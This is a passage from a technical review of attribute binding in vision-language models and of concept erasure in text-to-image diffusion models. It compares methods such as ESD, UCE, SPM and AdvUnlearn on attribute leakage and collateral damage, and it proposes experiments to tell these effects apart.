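This left the picture and the information about colours unchanged, but when asked for the colour of object A, the model gave the colour of object B. Success rates ranged from 93% to 99% across pairs of positions. The exchange worked best in the layers that look up features, and much less well in earlier ones. A model can therefore represent both colours correctly and still report the wrong one because its index points to the wrong place. This error is much like the selection errors that Alleman and colleagues found in monkeys.

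The index was weaker when objects shared features. Assouel and colleagues replaced it with an average taken from pictures in which the objects were more distinct and the missing object was in the same position:

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects with shared features | Shared features, index replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that a poor index causes some of the errors. But it also gave the model the correct position. Since even this help recovered only about half the loss, something else must also go wrong, perhaps when the model looks up the features.

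Cui, Prakash and colleagues traced the index to its source in five models (*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, 2026). Most of it comes from the vision encoder, which converts the picture into tokens, and the language model adds to it. A detector trained to read an object's place in a row from the object's own tokens could also read it from the background nearby. Strengthening this spatial information in all the tokens corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about photographs.

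Removing an object's own tokens might therefore leave traces of its index in the background. But some of those traces may have little to do with the object, since a patch on the left of a picture could encode "left" even if nothing were there.

### How much binding information a model contains

An index is one way to encode which features belong together. Huang and colleagues' two measures of binding information don't depend on the method a model uses. Suppose a card is equally likely to show any of these four pairs:

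- a red square and a blue circle
- a blue square and a red circle
- a green square and a yellow circle
- a yellow square and a green circle

Identifying the card takes two bits of information. An accurate list of features provides one, because it shows whether the colours are red and blue or green and yellow. I(O; Z) is therefore 1 for the list and 2 for a representation that identifies the card. I(O; Z | F) counts only the information about which colour belongs to which shape, so it is 0 for the list and 1 for the representation that identifies the card.

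Huang and colleagues applied both measures to DINOv2, a widely used vision encoder. Each picture contained 18 coloured shapes out of 64 possible ones. They compared the encoder's summary token, a single vector for the whole picture, with its full set of spatial tokens, one for each patch:

| Representation | I(O; Z) | I(O; Z \| F) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary token | 19.4 bits (48.5% of the maximum) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
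| All spatial tokens | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The encoder contained nearly all the binding information, but more than half of it was missing from the summary token. These figures are estimates from trained decoders, and a better decoder might recover more from the summary token. The missing information may be one reason why CLIP, which compares a single vector for the image with a single vector for each label, is unreliable at recognising wooden birds.

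A linear decoder found only 0.3 bits of binding information in the summary token beyond the features themselves, while a decoder that could multiply parts of the token's vector together found 12.5 bits. A layer-by-layer test of an edited image model should use both types, because the edit might make binding information harder for a linear decoder to find without removing it.

### What removal should do

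Savietto and colleagues' formula becomes a deletion if its last term is left out:

h′ = h − (h·v_A)·v_A

If v_A is the direction for red, removing it removes red from the tokens of every red object. This follows from the algebra, but none of these studies tested how a model then describes two red objects. Saha and colleagues saw something similar in image-generation models, where erasing "blue couch" also stopped the model from generating a blue chair.

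An edit could instead delete an object but leave its features. Suppose a picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and an edit removes "square" from the square's tokens but leaves "red" and the index. If the model works as Assouel and colleagues describe, it answers a question about the circle's colour by going to the circle's position, where it finds blue. The left-over "red" stays at the square's position, so it shouldn't cause an error unless the edit also disturbs the index.

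| Change | Expected result | Evidence in these models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a colour from every token | All objects of that colour lose it | Follows from the formula; no test with two such objects |
| Delete a shape but leave its colour and index | The colour stays in place without an object | Not tested |
| Delete an object's tokens but leave its index in the background | The model may look up an empty place or report a neighbour's colour | Not tested |
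| Exchange the indices of two objects | Their colours change places in the answer | Tested by Assouel and colleagues |

Testing the two remaining removals would require only open models and simple pictures. Researchers could apply each removal and count how often the model calls the circle red, then compare that with the count when the square is painted out of the picture instead. Painting out the square removes its shape, its colour and any index that depends on it, so the second count shows how the model answers after a clean removal.

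Vision-language models read pictures rather than draw them, so even clear results from them may not carry over to image generators. A circle in a picture always has a colour for the model to find, but SEE's prompts don't state a material for the bird, so no other material competes with a left-over "wooden". An image generator must also decide where to put the bench and the bird, while a vision-language model receives both in fixed places.

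Researchers could look for an index in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention keys. Over many prompts, they would average an adjective's key when it describes the first noun and again when it describes the second, then subtract the first average from the second. If the keys contain an index, adding this difference to the key of "wooden" in "a wooden bench and a bird" should make the unedited model draw a wooden bird. If it does, they could then check whether erasing "bench" moves the key of "wooden" in the same direction.

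## Removing nudity and disturbing colours elsewhere

The best evidence that erasure damages binding comes from prompts that don't mention the erased concept. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma and colleagues used a range of erasure methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then prompted the edited models with harmless scenes such as "a green banana and a brown dog".

The edit targets neither the banana nor the dog, so a left-over attribute can't explain a brown banana. It could explain errors on SEE's leakage prompts, because every one of them names the erased object. If an edited model does worse than the original on the banana and the dog, it has become worse either at binding or at drawing the objects at all. Telling these apart depends on how the benchmarks score the pictures.

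### What the two benchmarks measure

Komaei Koma and colleagues used two benchmarks of composition. Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *T2I-CompBench++*, provide 8,000 prompts in eight categories, including colour, shape, texture and spatial relations, with 300 test prompts in each. Most of the colour prompts have the form "a red flower and a yellow vase". BLIP, one of the verifiers in SEE, answers a separate question about each object, and the score is the product of its two probabilities of "yes":

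score = P(yes | "a green banana?") × P(yes | "a brown dog?")

Separate questions make it harder for BLIP to confuse the two objects, but the product hides the type of error. Suppose that BLIP gives a probability of 0.9 to a correct object and 0.1 to one that is missing or has the wrong colour. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

| Picture | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Green banana and brown dog | 0.81 |
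| Brown banana and brown dog | 0.09 |
| Brown dog, no banana | 0.09 |
| Brown banana and green dog | 0.01 |

A banana that has taken the dog's colour scores the same as a missing banana. This model often leaves out objects even before an edit, as Chen and colleagues found using prompts with two animals.

The other benchmark, *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), can separate these errors. It finds each object with an object detector, crops it out, replaces its background with grey, and has CLIP choose its colour from a list. An image counts as correct only if it matches the whole prompt, but the software also records whether an object was missing or had the wrong colour. *GenEval*'s verdicts agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between two people.

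GenEval has six tasks: drawing one object, two objects, a given number of objects, one object in a given colour, two objects in given positions, and two objects in different colours. Only the last tests whether colours go to the right objects. Dividing its score by the two-object score estimates how often the colours are right when both objects appear, but only roughly, because the two tasks use different prompts. If an edit lowered the two-object score from 40% to 30% and the two-colour score from 8% to 6%, the ratio would stay at 20%, giving no sign of binding damage.

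### How much binding the edits cost

Compared with the unedited model, colour binding fell by 1.6% with UCE, 3.2% with SPM, about 27% with ESD, and 97% with EraseDiff, a fine-tuning method that Saha and colleagues did not test.

The 97% is not a good measure of binding. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' sample images, models edited with EraseDiff and SalUn, another aggressive method, often produced much the same scene from different random seeds or left objects out. Such models have lost far more than the ability to match colours with objects.

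ESD's 27% drop is more informative, but missing or badly drawn objects could also contribute to it. Because the score is a product, it would fall by 27% if each probability of "yes" fell by only about 15%. An edit could cause that by making every object slightly harder to recognize, without putting any colour on the wrong object. The result shows that ESD harms pictures unrelated to nudity. Binding damage is probably part of that harm, but how much of it is uncertain.

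The shape scores often rose after the edit. Shape prompts have the same form as colour prompts, so a general loss of binding should have lowered the shape scores too. Perhaps the damage is specific to colour. The shape scores may also be less reliable, since the list of shapes includes "big", "small" and "tall", which are as hard to judge from a picture as the size of the donut in SEE.

Erasure impaired spatial relations most on average. If erasure damages binding by making locations less precise, we would expect this result from the case of R.M., the patient who couldn't locate objects.

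However, many of the spatial prompts in T2I-CompBench++ include people, as in "a girl on the left of a horse". An edit against nudity could easily make a model worse at drawing people, and the score requires the detector to find both the girl and the horse. Results for prompts with only animals and objects would show how much of the loss concerns position. Spatial scores can also be low before any edit. When Ghosh and colleagues introduced GenEval, the best model they tested placed objects correctly in only 15% of images, and at that level losing a few correct images is a large relative drop.

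### Stronger erasure and its exceptions

Komaei Koma and colleagues found that the methods that removed nudity most thoroughly often did the most harm to attribute binding, spatial relations and counting, while those that preserved composition often failed to remove nudity reliably. Figures that Dai and colleagues collected for their own comparison fit this pattern. On 4,703 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, a detector found 751 exposed body parts in the unedited model's pictures, 165 after UCE and 55 after a version of ESD. ESD also lost far more colour binding than UCE.

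ESD's training objective suggests why. It moves the model's noise estimate for the erased concept c towards

ε₀(∅) − η·[ε₀(c) − ε₀(∅)]

where ε₀ is the original model's estimate, ∅ is empty text, and η sets the strength of the edit. This pushes the estimate past the one for empty text and away from the concept. The objective contains no term for any other prompt, so nothing in it penalizes a change to green bananas.

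In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained ESD against prompts designed to bring nudity back. The success rate of these attacks fell from 73% to 43%, but FID, a measure of how far a model's pictures differ from real ones, rose from 18.2 to 26.5, compared with 16.7 for the unedited model. Their final method, AdvUnlearn, therefore adds a penalty for changing the noise estimates on harmless prompts. It also edits the text encoder instead of the denoising network, which gave a better balance between robustness and picture quality.

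ACE is an exception to the trade-off, since it removed nudity effectively and largely preserved composition. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, designed it to stop people from recreating an erased concept by editing an existing picture. In that situation the user's text may not name the concept, so ACE also changes the model's estimate for empty text. The final estimate at each denoising step is

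ε = ε(∅) + ω·[ε(prompt) − ε(∅)]

If training moves ε(∅) by an amount δ, the final estimate moves by (1 − ω)·δ. At the common setting of ω = 7.5, it moves 6.5 times as far as ε(∅), in the opposite direction. Moving the estimate for empty text towards nudity therefore pushes pictures away from nudity, whatever the prompt.

This seems likely to cause widespread damage, because it affects the banana and the dog too, so ACE has two safeguards. It penalizes changes to the estimates for a set of related concepts that a language model selects. When it calculates the new target for empty text, it also picks a random concept from this set and subtracts that concept's direction, so that the edit doesn't suppress that concept as well.

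The rest of ACE's objective is the same as ESD's. An edit can evidently include that objective and affect every prompt without harming composition much, so strong erasure doesn't have to damage binding. The safeguards are the most obvious reason, but ACE also trains a small add-on to the network, which may limit the damage by itself.

### Methods that leak without losing colour binding

The nudity study includes all six methods in SEE, with AdvUnlearn labelled "ADV". The comparison among UCE, SPM and ESD is the most informative. The unedited model's leakage rate was 35%.

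| Method | Loss of colour binding after removing nudity | Leakage after removing an object | Rise in leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 1.6% | 52.1% | 17 points |
| SPM | 3.2% | 61.1% | 26 points |
| ESD | about 27% | 60.9% | 26 points |

SPM and ESD leaked almost equally often, although ESD lost about eight times as much colour binding. If binding damage were the main cause of leakage, ESD should have leaked much more than SPM. The figures suggest that left-over attributes and binding damage are separate problems, and that a method can have one without much of the other.

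SPM is a weaker example than it seems, though, because of how its adapter works. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, add a correction to the output of selected layers:

y = W·x + γ·(v_reg·x)·v_sig

Here x is the layer's input and W its original weights. The vector v_sig is the correction, and v_reg determines how strongly an input triggers it. The factor γ is the larger of the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the erased concept and the share of the concept's tokens that appear in the prompt.

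For "a wooden bench and a bird", γ is 1 when the erased concept is "bench", because the prompt contains the whole name. For "a green banana and a brown dog", γ should be low when the erased concept is "nudity". If both studies used this feature, SPM's adapter was turned down in the colour test but ran at full strength in the leakage test. SPM might damage binding whenever it is active, even if the harmless prompts hardly show it.

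This could also explain why SPM preserved other concepts worst of all six methods in SEE but barely disturbed colours when it removed nudity. SEE's prompts are short and name everyday objects, so the CLIP similarity between a prompt about a bus and "car" may be high enough to turn the adapter up.

UCE is better evidence for separate causes because its changed weights apply to every prompt. The binding damage measured in the nudity study is probably too small to explain UCE's 17-point rise in leakage, let alone the 30-point rise for colours.

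The five methods other than SPM, however, rank in almost the same order in both studies, so those that lost more colour binding also tended to leak more. Binding damage could therefore add to leakage, or an imprecise edit could cause both. Six methods are too few to decide between these possibilities, and the argument for separate causes rests mainly on two of them.

The studies also erased different things. Nudity is a broad concept that affects how a model draws people, while a bench is a single kind of object, and the same method can perform very differently on the two. Dai and colleagues also collected results from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for erasing objects and artistic styles. After EraseDiff removed an object, a classifier still recognized the other objects 94% of the time, compared with 39% after UCE. This is the reverse of the nudity study, in which UCE did little harm and EraseDiff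 ruined the pictures. So although UCE caused only a small loss of colour binding when it removed nudity, it may cause a larger one when it removes a bench.

The measures also differ, because the colour score falls for almost any fault in the picture, not only a misplaced attribute. A 27% loss cannot be compared with a 26-point rise, so the table is useful only for comparing how the methods rank.

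### One experiment for both effects

Measuring leakage and binding in the same edited models would remove most of these problems. Researchers would erase "bench" with each method and then give every model three kinds of prompt. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Prompt | Left-over attribute | Binding damage on every prompt | Binding damage only when the prompt names the bench |
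| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A red bench and a bird | More red birds | More red birds | More red birds |
| A red cup and a blue plate | No change | More misplaced colours | No change |
| A bench, a red cup and a blue plate | No change | More misplaced colours | More misplaced colours |

The three-object prompt is mainly for methods like SPM. It mentions the bench, so the adapter is active, but gives the bench no colour that could be left over. Cups and plates are a reasonable choice because they have little in common with benches. Wang and colleagues prove in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that robust erasure must harm concepts that overlap with the target, so a chair would be a poor substitute for the cup.

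GenEval's method of cropping each object and classifying its colour would work for all three prompts. Researchers should count only images that contain every object except the bench, and record whether each object has its own colour, another object's colour or a colour not in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 will often leave out the cup or the plate, so the experiment needs many images per prompt. The unedited model would provide the baseline for each prompt.

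Suppose that ΔL is the rise in red birds, beyond any rise in birds of colours the prompt didn't mention, and ΔB is the rise in misplaced colours on the cup and plate. Researchers could vary the strength of one method, for example by changing η in ESD, and fit the line

ΔL = a + b·ΔB

A positive a would mean that leakage increases even when binding is intact, as expected if the attribute is left over after its object is removed. A positive b would mean that leakage grows with binding damage. But a stronger edit also removes more benches and leaves more colours without an object, so b could be positive even if binding damage had no effect on leakage.

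Researchers could test whether binding damage contributes to leakage by changing the damage directly. They would train two models with ESD, one as usual and one with a penalty like AdvUnlearn's for changing the model's estimates on prompts with two coloured objects, such as "a green vase and a yellow hat". They would then compare versions of the two models that remove the bench equally often. If the penalty restored the colours of the cup and plate but left just as many red birds, the two effects would have separate causes. If red birds also became rarer, binding damage would be a likely contributor to leakage.

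Much of the software for this already exists. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) combines twelve erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in one program, including UCE, MACE, ESD and AdvUnlearn. None of its nine measures covers attribute leakage, but users can add measures and methods without changing the core program. SPM would have to be added, since the prompt with three objects matters most for that method.

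## Overlapping concepts and the limits of a precise edit

The remaining explanation for the wooden bird is concept overlap. If a model represents benches and chairs similarly, even a careful edit may be unable to remove one without affecting the other. Wang and colleagues prove a minimum for how much thorough erasure must disturb other concepts. This minimum rises with the overlap coefficient κ, the share of the target's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy.

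### Estimating the overlap

Computing the volume of such a region is impractical, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They run Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept's name. Halfway through denoising, they record the output of one cross-attention layer and average it over the image, which gives one vector per prompt. From ten related concepts, they keep as neighbours those whose average vector is close to the target's. Their estimate of κ is the share of the target's vectors that lie within a threshold distance of at least one neighbour's vector. The threshold is the median distance between pairs of the target's own vectors.

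The estimates are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. The ranking changes little between denoising steps, but castle's value drops from 0.77 at step 10 of 50, when horse's is 0.80, to 0.20 at step 40. Models seem to misplace attributes mainly in the early steps, when even castle has high overlap.

The choice of neighbours is a bigger problem. Dog's neighbours are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. An edit that removes dogs should remove labradors too, yet here a missing labrador counts as damage. In Saha and colleagues' test, by contrast, a model fails if it still draws cars after an edit to "vehicle". Much of horse's overlap also comes from horses. Mare alone covers 78% of its vectors, compared with 41% for donkey and 30% for zebra. Castle and cat are fairer cases, because palaces and cathedrals are not castles, and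 cat's neighbours are mostly wild species such as lynx and tiger.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem uses three quantities besides κ:

- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ is the limit within which the edit must keep the average movement of activations for other concepts' prompts.
- L limits how quickly pictures change with activations. If two activations are a distance x apart, the probability of drawing a given concept differs by at most L·x.

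It then states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

The proof starts with a prompt that makes the original model draw a horse. After the edit, the probability of a horse is at most ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the horse's region, so the edit also moves some of their activations. If κ is above zero, no edit can achieve both ε = 0 and γ = 0.

With ε = 0.05, the minimum values of γ are:

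| Target | κ | If L = 1 | If L = 0.174 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.89 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| Castle | 0.27 | 0.26 | 1.5 |

The value L = 1 is only illustrative. Wang and colleagues estimate L at about 0.174 by comparing different prompts in the unedited model, but the proof requires L for the same prompt before and after an edit.

They also measured how far activations moved when a fine-tuning method called TRUST erased "horse". The activations for pony, donkey and deer moved by 8.8 on average, and those for castle and car by 3.1. The lower bound of 4.4 therefore holds for the horse's relatives but not for the unrelated concepts.

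This exposes a weak step in the proof. γ is an average over all other concepts, and the appendix assumption is that at least a fraction κ of their prompts fall in the overlap. But κ is a fraction of the horse's region, not of other concepts' prompts. Only seven of the 64 other concepts in the main test vocabulary are neighbours of horse. Even if every prompt for those seven fell inside the horse's region, that would be 11% of prompts, not 81%. The bound is therefore plausible for an average over close neighbours, but not for one over everything a model can draw.

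A second limitation is that γ measures how far activations move, not how much the picture visibly degrades. L sets a maximum on how much a picture changes when its activation moves, but no minimum. The theorem therefore shows that the donkey's activations must move, but whether the donkeys look any worse has to be tested by experiment.

### Thirteen methods and three models

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on the five targets. They prompted each edited model with the target's name, indirect descriptions such as "a jockey at the racetrack", and the names of related and unrelated concepts. The table gives average results for five of the methods, in per cent. The last two columns are relative to the unedited model.

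| Method | Target removed when named | Target returns from indirect prompts | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| SAeUron (four targets) | 78.4 | 27.6 | 59.0 | 89.2 |

On average, no method both removed the target from more than 90% of images and kept more than 80% of related concepts. TRUST came closest, removing the target from 94% of images and keeping 76% of related concepts. For individual targets, methods passed both thresholds only for castle and snake, which had the lowest κ of the ten. Snake was one of five targets that Wang and colleagues added later.

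The link between κ and visible damage is weaker than the dog result suggests. With STEREO, a method trained to resist attempts to bring the concept back, the share of related concepts kept fell from 32% for castle to 2% for dog, but the concepts related to dog include labradors, which a dog edit should remove. In the fairer comparison between castle and cat, κ nearly triples while the share kept falls only from 32% to 28%. ESD and SalUn did slightly more damage to concepts related to castle than to those related to cat, although castle has the lower κ. For the five added targets, the average share kept across four methods fell only from 65% to 59% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

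Activations followed κ much more closely. Cat's κ is 2.9 times as high as castle's, and under STEREO the activations of cat's neighbours moved 3.1 times as far as those of castle's neighbours. Overlap seems to predict how far an edit moves the neighbours' activations better than it predicts whether the model can still draw them.

Damage to related concepts also occurs in newer models. For ESD edits to "dog" that were about equally effective, the three models compare as follows:

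| Model | Dog removed | Related concepts kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 75% | 94% |
| SDXL | 77% | 77% |
| FLUX | 78% | 36% |

On SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, ESD did more damage when the target had a higher κ, though the test covered only cat, castle and dog. Castle's κ was 0.72 on SDXL, so a concept that is fairly isolated in one model may not be in another. On FLUX, ESD damaged related concepts far more than unrelated ones, but Wang and colleagues couldn't test the role of κ because FLUX has no matching cross-attention layer and their substitute measure gave almost complete overlap even between an airplane and a teapot.

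They also looked for overlap in the text encoders. In SDXL's CLIP embeddings, nine of ten concepts had a κ of 1, and the tenth, castle, had a κ of 0. In SDXL's denoising network, only three of the same ten concepts showed any overlap. In FLUX's T5 encoder, κ was 0 for all five original targets at every layer tested.

The estimate for T5 is zero because, at the encoder's final layer, even the nearest candidate was too far away to qualify as a neighbour. This doesn't show that the regions are fully separate, since the estimate is automatically zero when there are no neighbours. Still, if overlapping text embeddings were the main cause of collateral damage, FLUX should have had the least damage, but it had the most. At least some of the damage must therefore arise in the denoising network or from how the edit changes it.

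Wang and colleagues suggest that similar trade-offs may arise in language models, but they have not tested this.

### Damage to things that only look similar

*Erasing More Than Intended?* avoids the problem with labradors by separating other names for the target from things that only resemble it. When its software erases "cat", a kitten or a tabby should disappear too, but a tiger or a cheetah should remain. The benchmark, EraseBench, tests five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often CLIP recognized each kind of concept, as a percentage averaged over ten erased objects.

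| Model | Erased object | Other names for it | Similar objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

UCE did little damage to similar objects but often left the target in place. The other four methods damaged similar objects almost equally, although the target remained three times as often under ESD as under Receler. Stronger erasure therefore didn't always do more damage to similar objects, but it sometimes did for narrower categories. After edits to concepts such as "goldfish", recognition of relatives such as the guppy fell from 92% to 67% under MACE and to 37% under Receler.

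The benchmark also covers pairs that people often name together, such as the sun and the moon. Erasing one concept in a pair cut recognition of the other from 88.5% to 57.5% under Receler, but only to 86% under UCE. An edit may therefore affect concepts linked by common phrases as well as those linked by appearance.

Telling the method which concepts to preserve helped only partly. As the researchers added tigers, panthers and other lookalikes to the list, those animals came out better but still distorted, and the cat began to reappear. This is the trade-off the theorem describes, occurring within a single edit.

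### Why overlap doesn't explain where the wood goes

The theorem concerns only how far activations move. Two edits could move the activations for "bird" equally far, yet one could produce deformed birds and the other wooden ones. κ also cannot reliably detect a binding error, because Wang and colleagues average each activation over the image. A wooden bench beside an ordinary bird could therefore produce averages similar to those for an ordinary bench beside a wooden bird.

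The comparison between methods also suggests that leakage and damage to neighbours are different problems. Four methods appear in both this study and the leakage test. Of these, RECE did the most damage to related concepts, keeping only 56%, but leaked second least. ESD kept 81%, the second-best result, but leaked most. The targets differed and four methods are few, but these results weaken the case for the close link between leakage and collateral damage found in Saha and colleagues' figures. Their figures cover preserved objects in general, while the results here cover only the target's closest relatives.

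The theorem does not apply to an attribute that many objects share, because the attribute's region can lie entirely within other concepts' regions while most of their prompts lie outside it. Suppose the target is "wooden" and the other concepts are all the objects a model can draw. Every wooden thing is also some object, so the whole region for "wooden" overlaps with other concepts and κ is 1. The assumption in the appendix would then require every prompt for another concept to fall in that region, which would mean that all cups, birds and clouds were wooden.

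Treating "bench" as the target and "wooden" as one of the other concepts works little better. Each wooden bench then lies in both regions, so κ is at least the share of benches that are wooden. Under the theorem, removing those benches would count as damage to "wooden", even though the edit is meant to remove them.

A more useful measure would leave out prompts that mention a bench and compare how far the edit moves the activations for "a wooden spoon" and "a metal spoon". If it moves the wooden one much farther, "bench" and "wooden" probably overlap enough to matter. But that overlap would probably produce a spoon that is no longer wooden, which is the opposite of leakage. Overlap between an object and its attribute therefore better explains why models that lost "blue couch" could no longer draw blue chairs than why a model would draw a wooden bird.

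If overlap between concepts doesn't determine which object becomes wooden, a design that protects chairs may still let birds become wooden. Leakage depends on how each design treats the adjective.

### Erasing the whole phrase

Erasing "wooden bench" instead of "bench" is meant to remove the wood along with its object, but in a permanent edit this tends to damage the attribute elsewhere, as the missing blue chairs show. CoGFD, a method from Xie and colleagues, tries to remove a combination and keep its parts. A language model builds a graph of the logical relations between concepts, which is used to determine what to erase and what to keep. Xie and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on the language model's reasoning and may inherit its biases. An engineer would also have to anticipate every phrase to erase.

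Removing an attribute thoroughly is also hard. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested LEACE on photographs of faces. LEACE removes an attribute from embeddings so that linear classifiers can't detect it. On new photographs, a linear classifier scored 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. The paper calls this "attribute leakage", meaning that the erased attribute can still be recovered, not that it has moved to another object. A linear edit that seems to have removed "wooden" might still leave enough information about it for a denoising network to use.

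HGSS, a method built by Dai and colleagues, avoids permanent damage to the attribute by deciding what to remove separately for each prompt. It also checks whole phrases, so a request to erase mammals doesn't remove the "bat" from "a baseball bat". When the target was a broad category, its members still appeared in 10% of images with HGSS, compared with 81% to 84% with methods that edit the model.

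Missing objects can't explain all of HGSS's low leakage. With word selection alone, the share of preserved concepts that the model drew fell from 31% to 21%. Adding the attention adjustment raised that share back to 30% and reduced leakage slightly further.

HGSS seems to be the only newer design discussed here with published figures for leakage from one object to another. For the others, we have to infer the likely effects from how they work.

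### Giving the attribute another object

An engineer can redirect "bench" to another object, such as a chair, instead of to empty text. "A wooden bench and a bird" should then produce a wooden chair and an ordinary bird, because "wooden" still has an object to describe. In the toy weight edit, the redirected noun carried the anchor plus some of the wood attribute, which would suit a chair.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses object anchors of this kind, redirecting horse to deer, automobile to truck and airplane to sky. It changes only the matrix that produces the keys in cross-attention. In principle, this changes where the model applies a word more than what the word adds there. The paper scores the edit by how often a classifier recognizes the erased object and the other objects, which can't detect a misplaced attribute. But the same anchors could be used to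 test for this. A metallic sky is harder to draw than a metallic deer, so attributes of an erased airplane might leak more than those of an erased horse.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) considers mixtures of concepts as anchors, as well as single concepts, and finds that images don't change in proportion to the mixture. An anchor halfway between "chair" and "table" might therefore not produce an object that can hold the attribute. In EraseBench, anchors such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh did not consistently improve pictures of other concepts. Anchors could still reduce leakage, because one could give "wooden" an object to attach to without protecting anything that resembles a bench.

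It therefore helps to record what a model draws instead of the target. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) examine these substitutes in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, as one of several tests of whether an edit has removed a concept or only steers the model away from it. A similar test for leakage would erase "bench" three times with the same method, using a different anchor each time: "chair", "sky" and empty text. If attributes leak because their object is missing, "chair" should produce the fewest wooden birds, and the chairs should be wooden. If wooden birds were equally common with all three anchors, the missing object would be a less likely cause.

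### Confining the edit to part of the picture

Some methods remove whatever occupies the target's place and try to leave the rest of the picture alone. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) introduces IRECE, which can be added to other erasure methods. At a chosen denoising step, IRECE uses the original model's attention maps to find the target's region and replaces it with random noise. Using the original model's maps is sensible because Saha and colleagues found that an edited model's attention scatters when the erased object survives.

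*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) works on the network's internal features instead. In its final stage, it sets the features at each location (x, y) to zero wherever the attention gate G, a map of where the target appears, reaches a threshold δ:

h(x, y) → 0 if G(x, y) ≥ δ

Both methods remove the bench's wood along with the bench, but this doesn't delete "wooden" from the prompt. The model still has to fill the gap, where the toy attention step gave "wooden" more than half of the weight and left "bird" as the only intact noun. A confined edit could therefore leave the original bird ordinary but still produce a second, wooden bird where the bench had been.

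Tang and colleagues found that adjectives' attention maps tend to spread beyond those of their nouns, so a mask based on "bench" might also miss some of the influence of "wooden". Hiding "wooden" from the masked region would solve the problem for the second bird, but the word could still affect the first bird through attention outside the mask.

Counting wooden objects separately inside and outside the mask would show which kind of error remains. Finding them only inside would suggest that the model is filling the gap with the wrong noun. Finding any outside would point to the embedding of "bird", stray attention, or layers that exchange information between locations.

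### Switching off individual features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ·dᵢ

Here dᵢ is a feature's direction and fᵢ is its strength. To erase a concept, engineers find the features that respond to it and reduce their strengths, often to zero.

SAeUron, one of the thirteen methods, works this way. When Wang and colleagues switched off only one feature for each target, the model kept 86% of the concepts related to cat and 82% of those related to horse, but only 4% of those related to dog. The "dog" feature was evidently also used for puppies and labradors, which an engineer might well want to remove. But dogs still appeared in 22% of images when the prompt named them, so removing a single feature was both too broad and incomplete.

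Newer designs are meant to separate the features better. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, use labels during training to assign each concept to one feature. They report a 9% improvement on objects over the best earlier autoencoder method on UnlearnCanvas, and a 28% improvement in accuracy when removing nine objects in sequence. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) points out that ordinary training doesn't force concepts apart, and adds a penalty that pulls together activations with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The labels can describe combinations, so the method can target cartoon-style dogs and leave ink-style dogs alone.

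These labels may greatly affect leakage, for the same reason as in the blue couch example. Switching off a separate feature for "bench" would leave "wooden" behind, while switching off a feature for "wooden bench" could remove both, so a dictionary that makes objects easier to remove cleanly could make leakage worse.

The material can also stay in place, as when Mazur and colleagues turned a baseball bat into a wooden stick. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports the opposite problem. It suppresses the features for nudity without naming a replacement, and for some prompts the model draws no people at all. An edit that names no replacement can evidently leave too much of an object or remove too much of the scene.

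Training two dictionaries on the same model would test whether the labels affect leakage. One would have separate labels for objects and attributes, and the other would have labels for whole descriptions such as "wooden bench". Researchers would use each dictionary to remove the bench, adjust the edits until both succeeded equally often, and then count wooden birds in the images that still contained a bird. More wooden birds with the first dictionary would mean that separating concepts more cleanly had made leakage worse.
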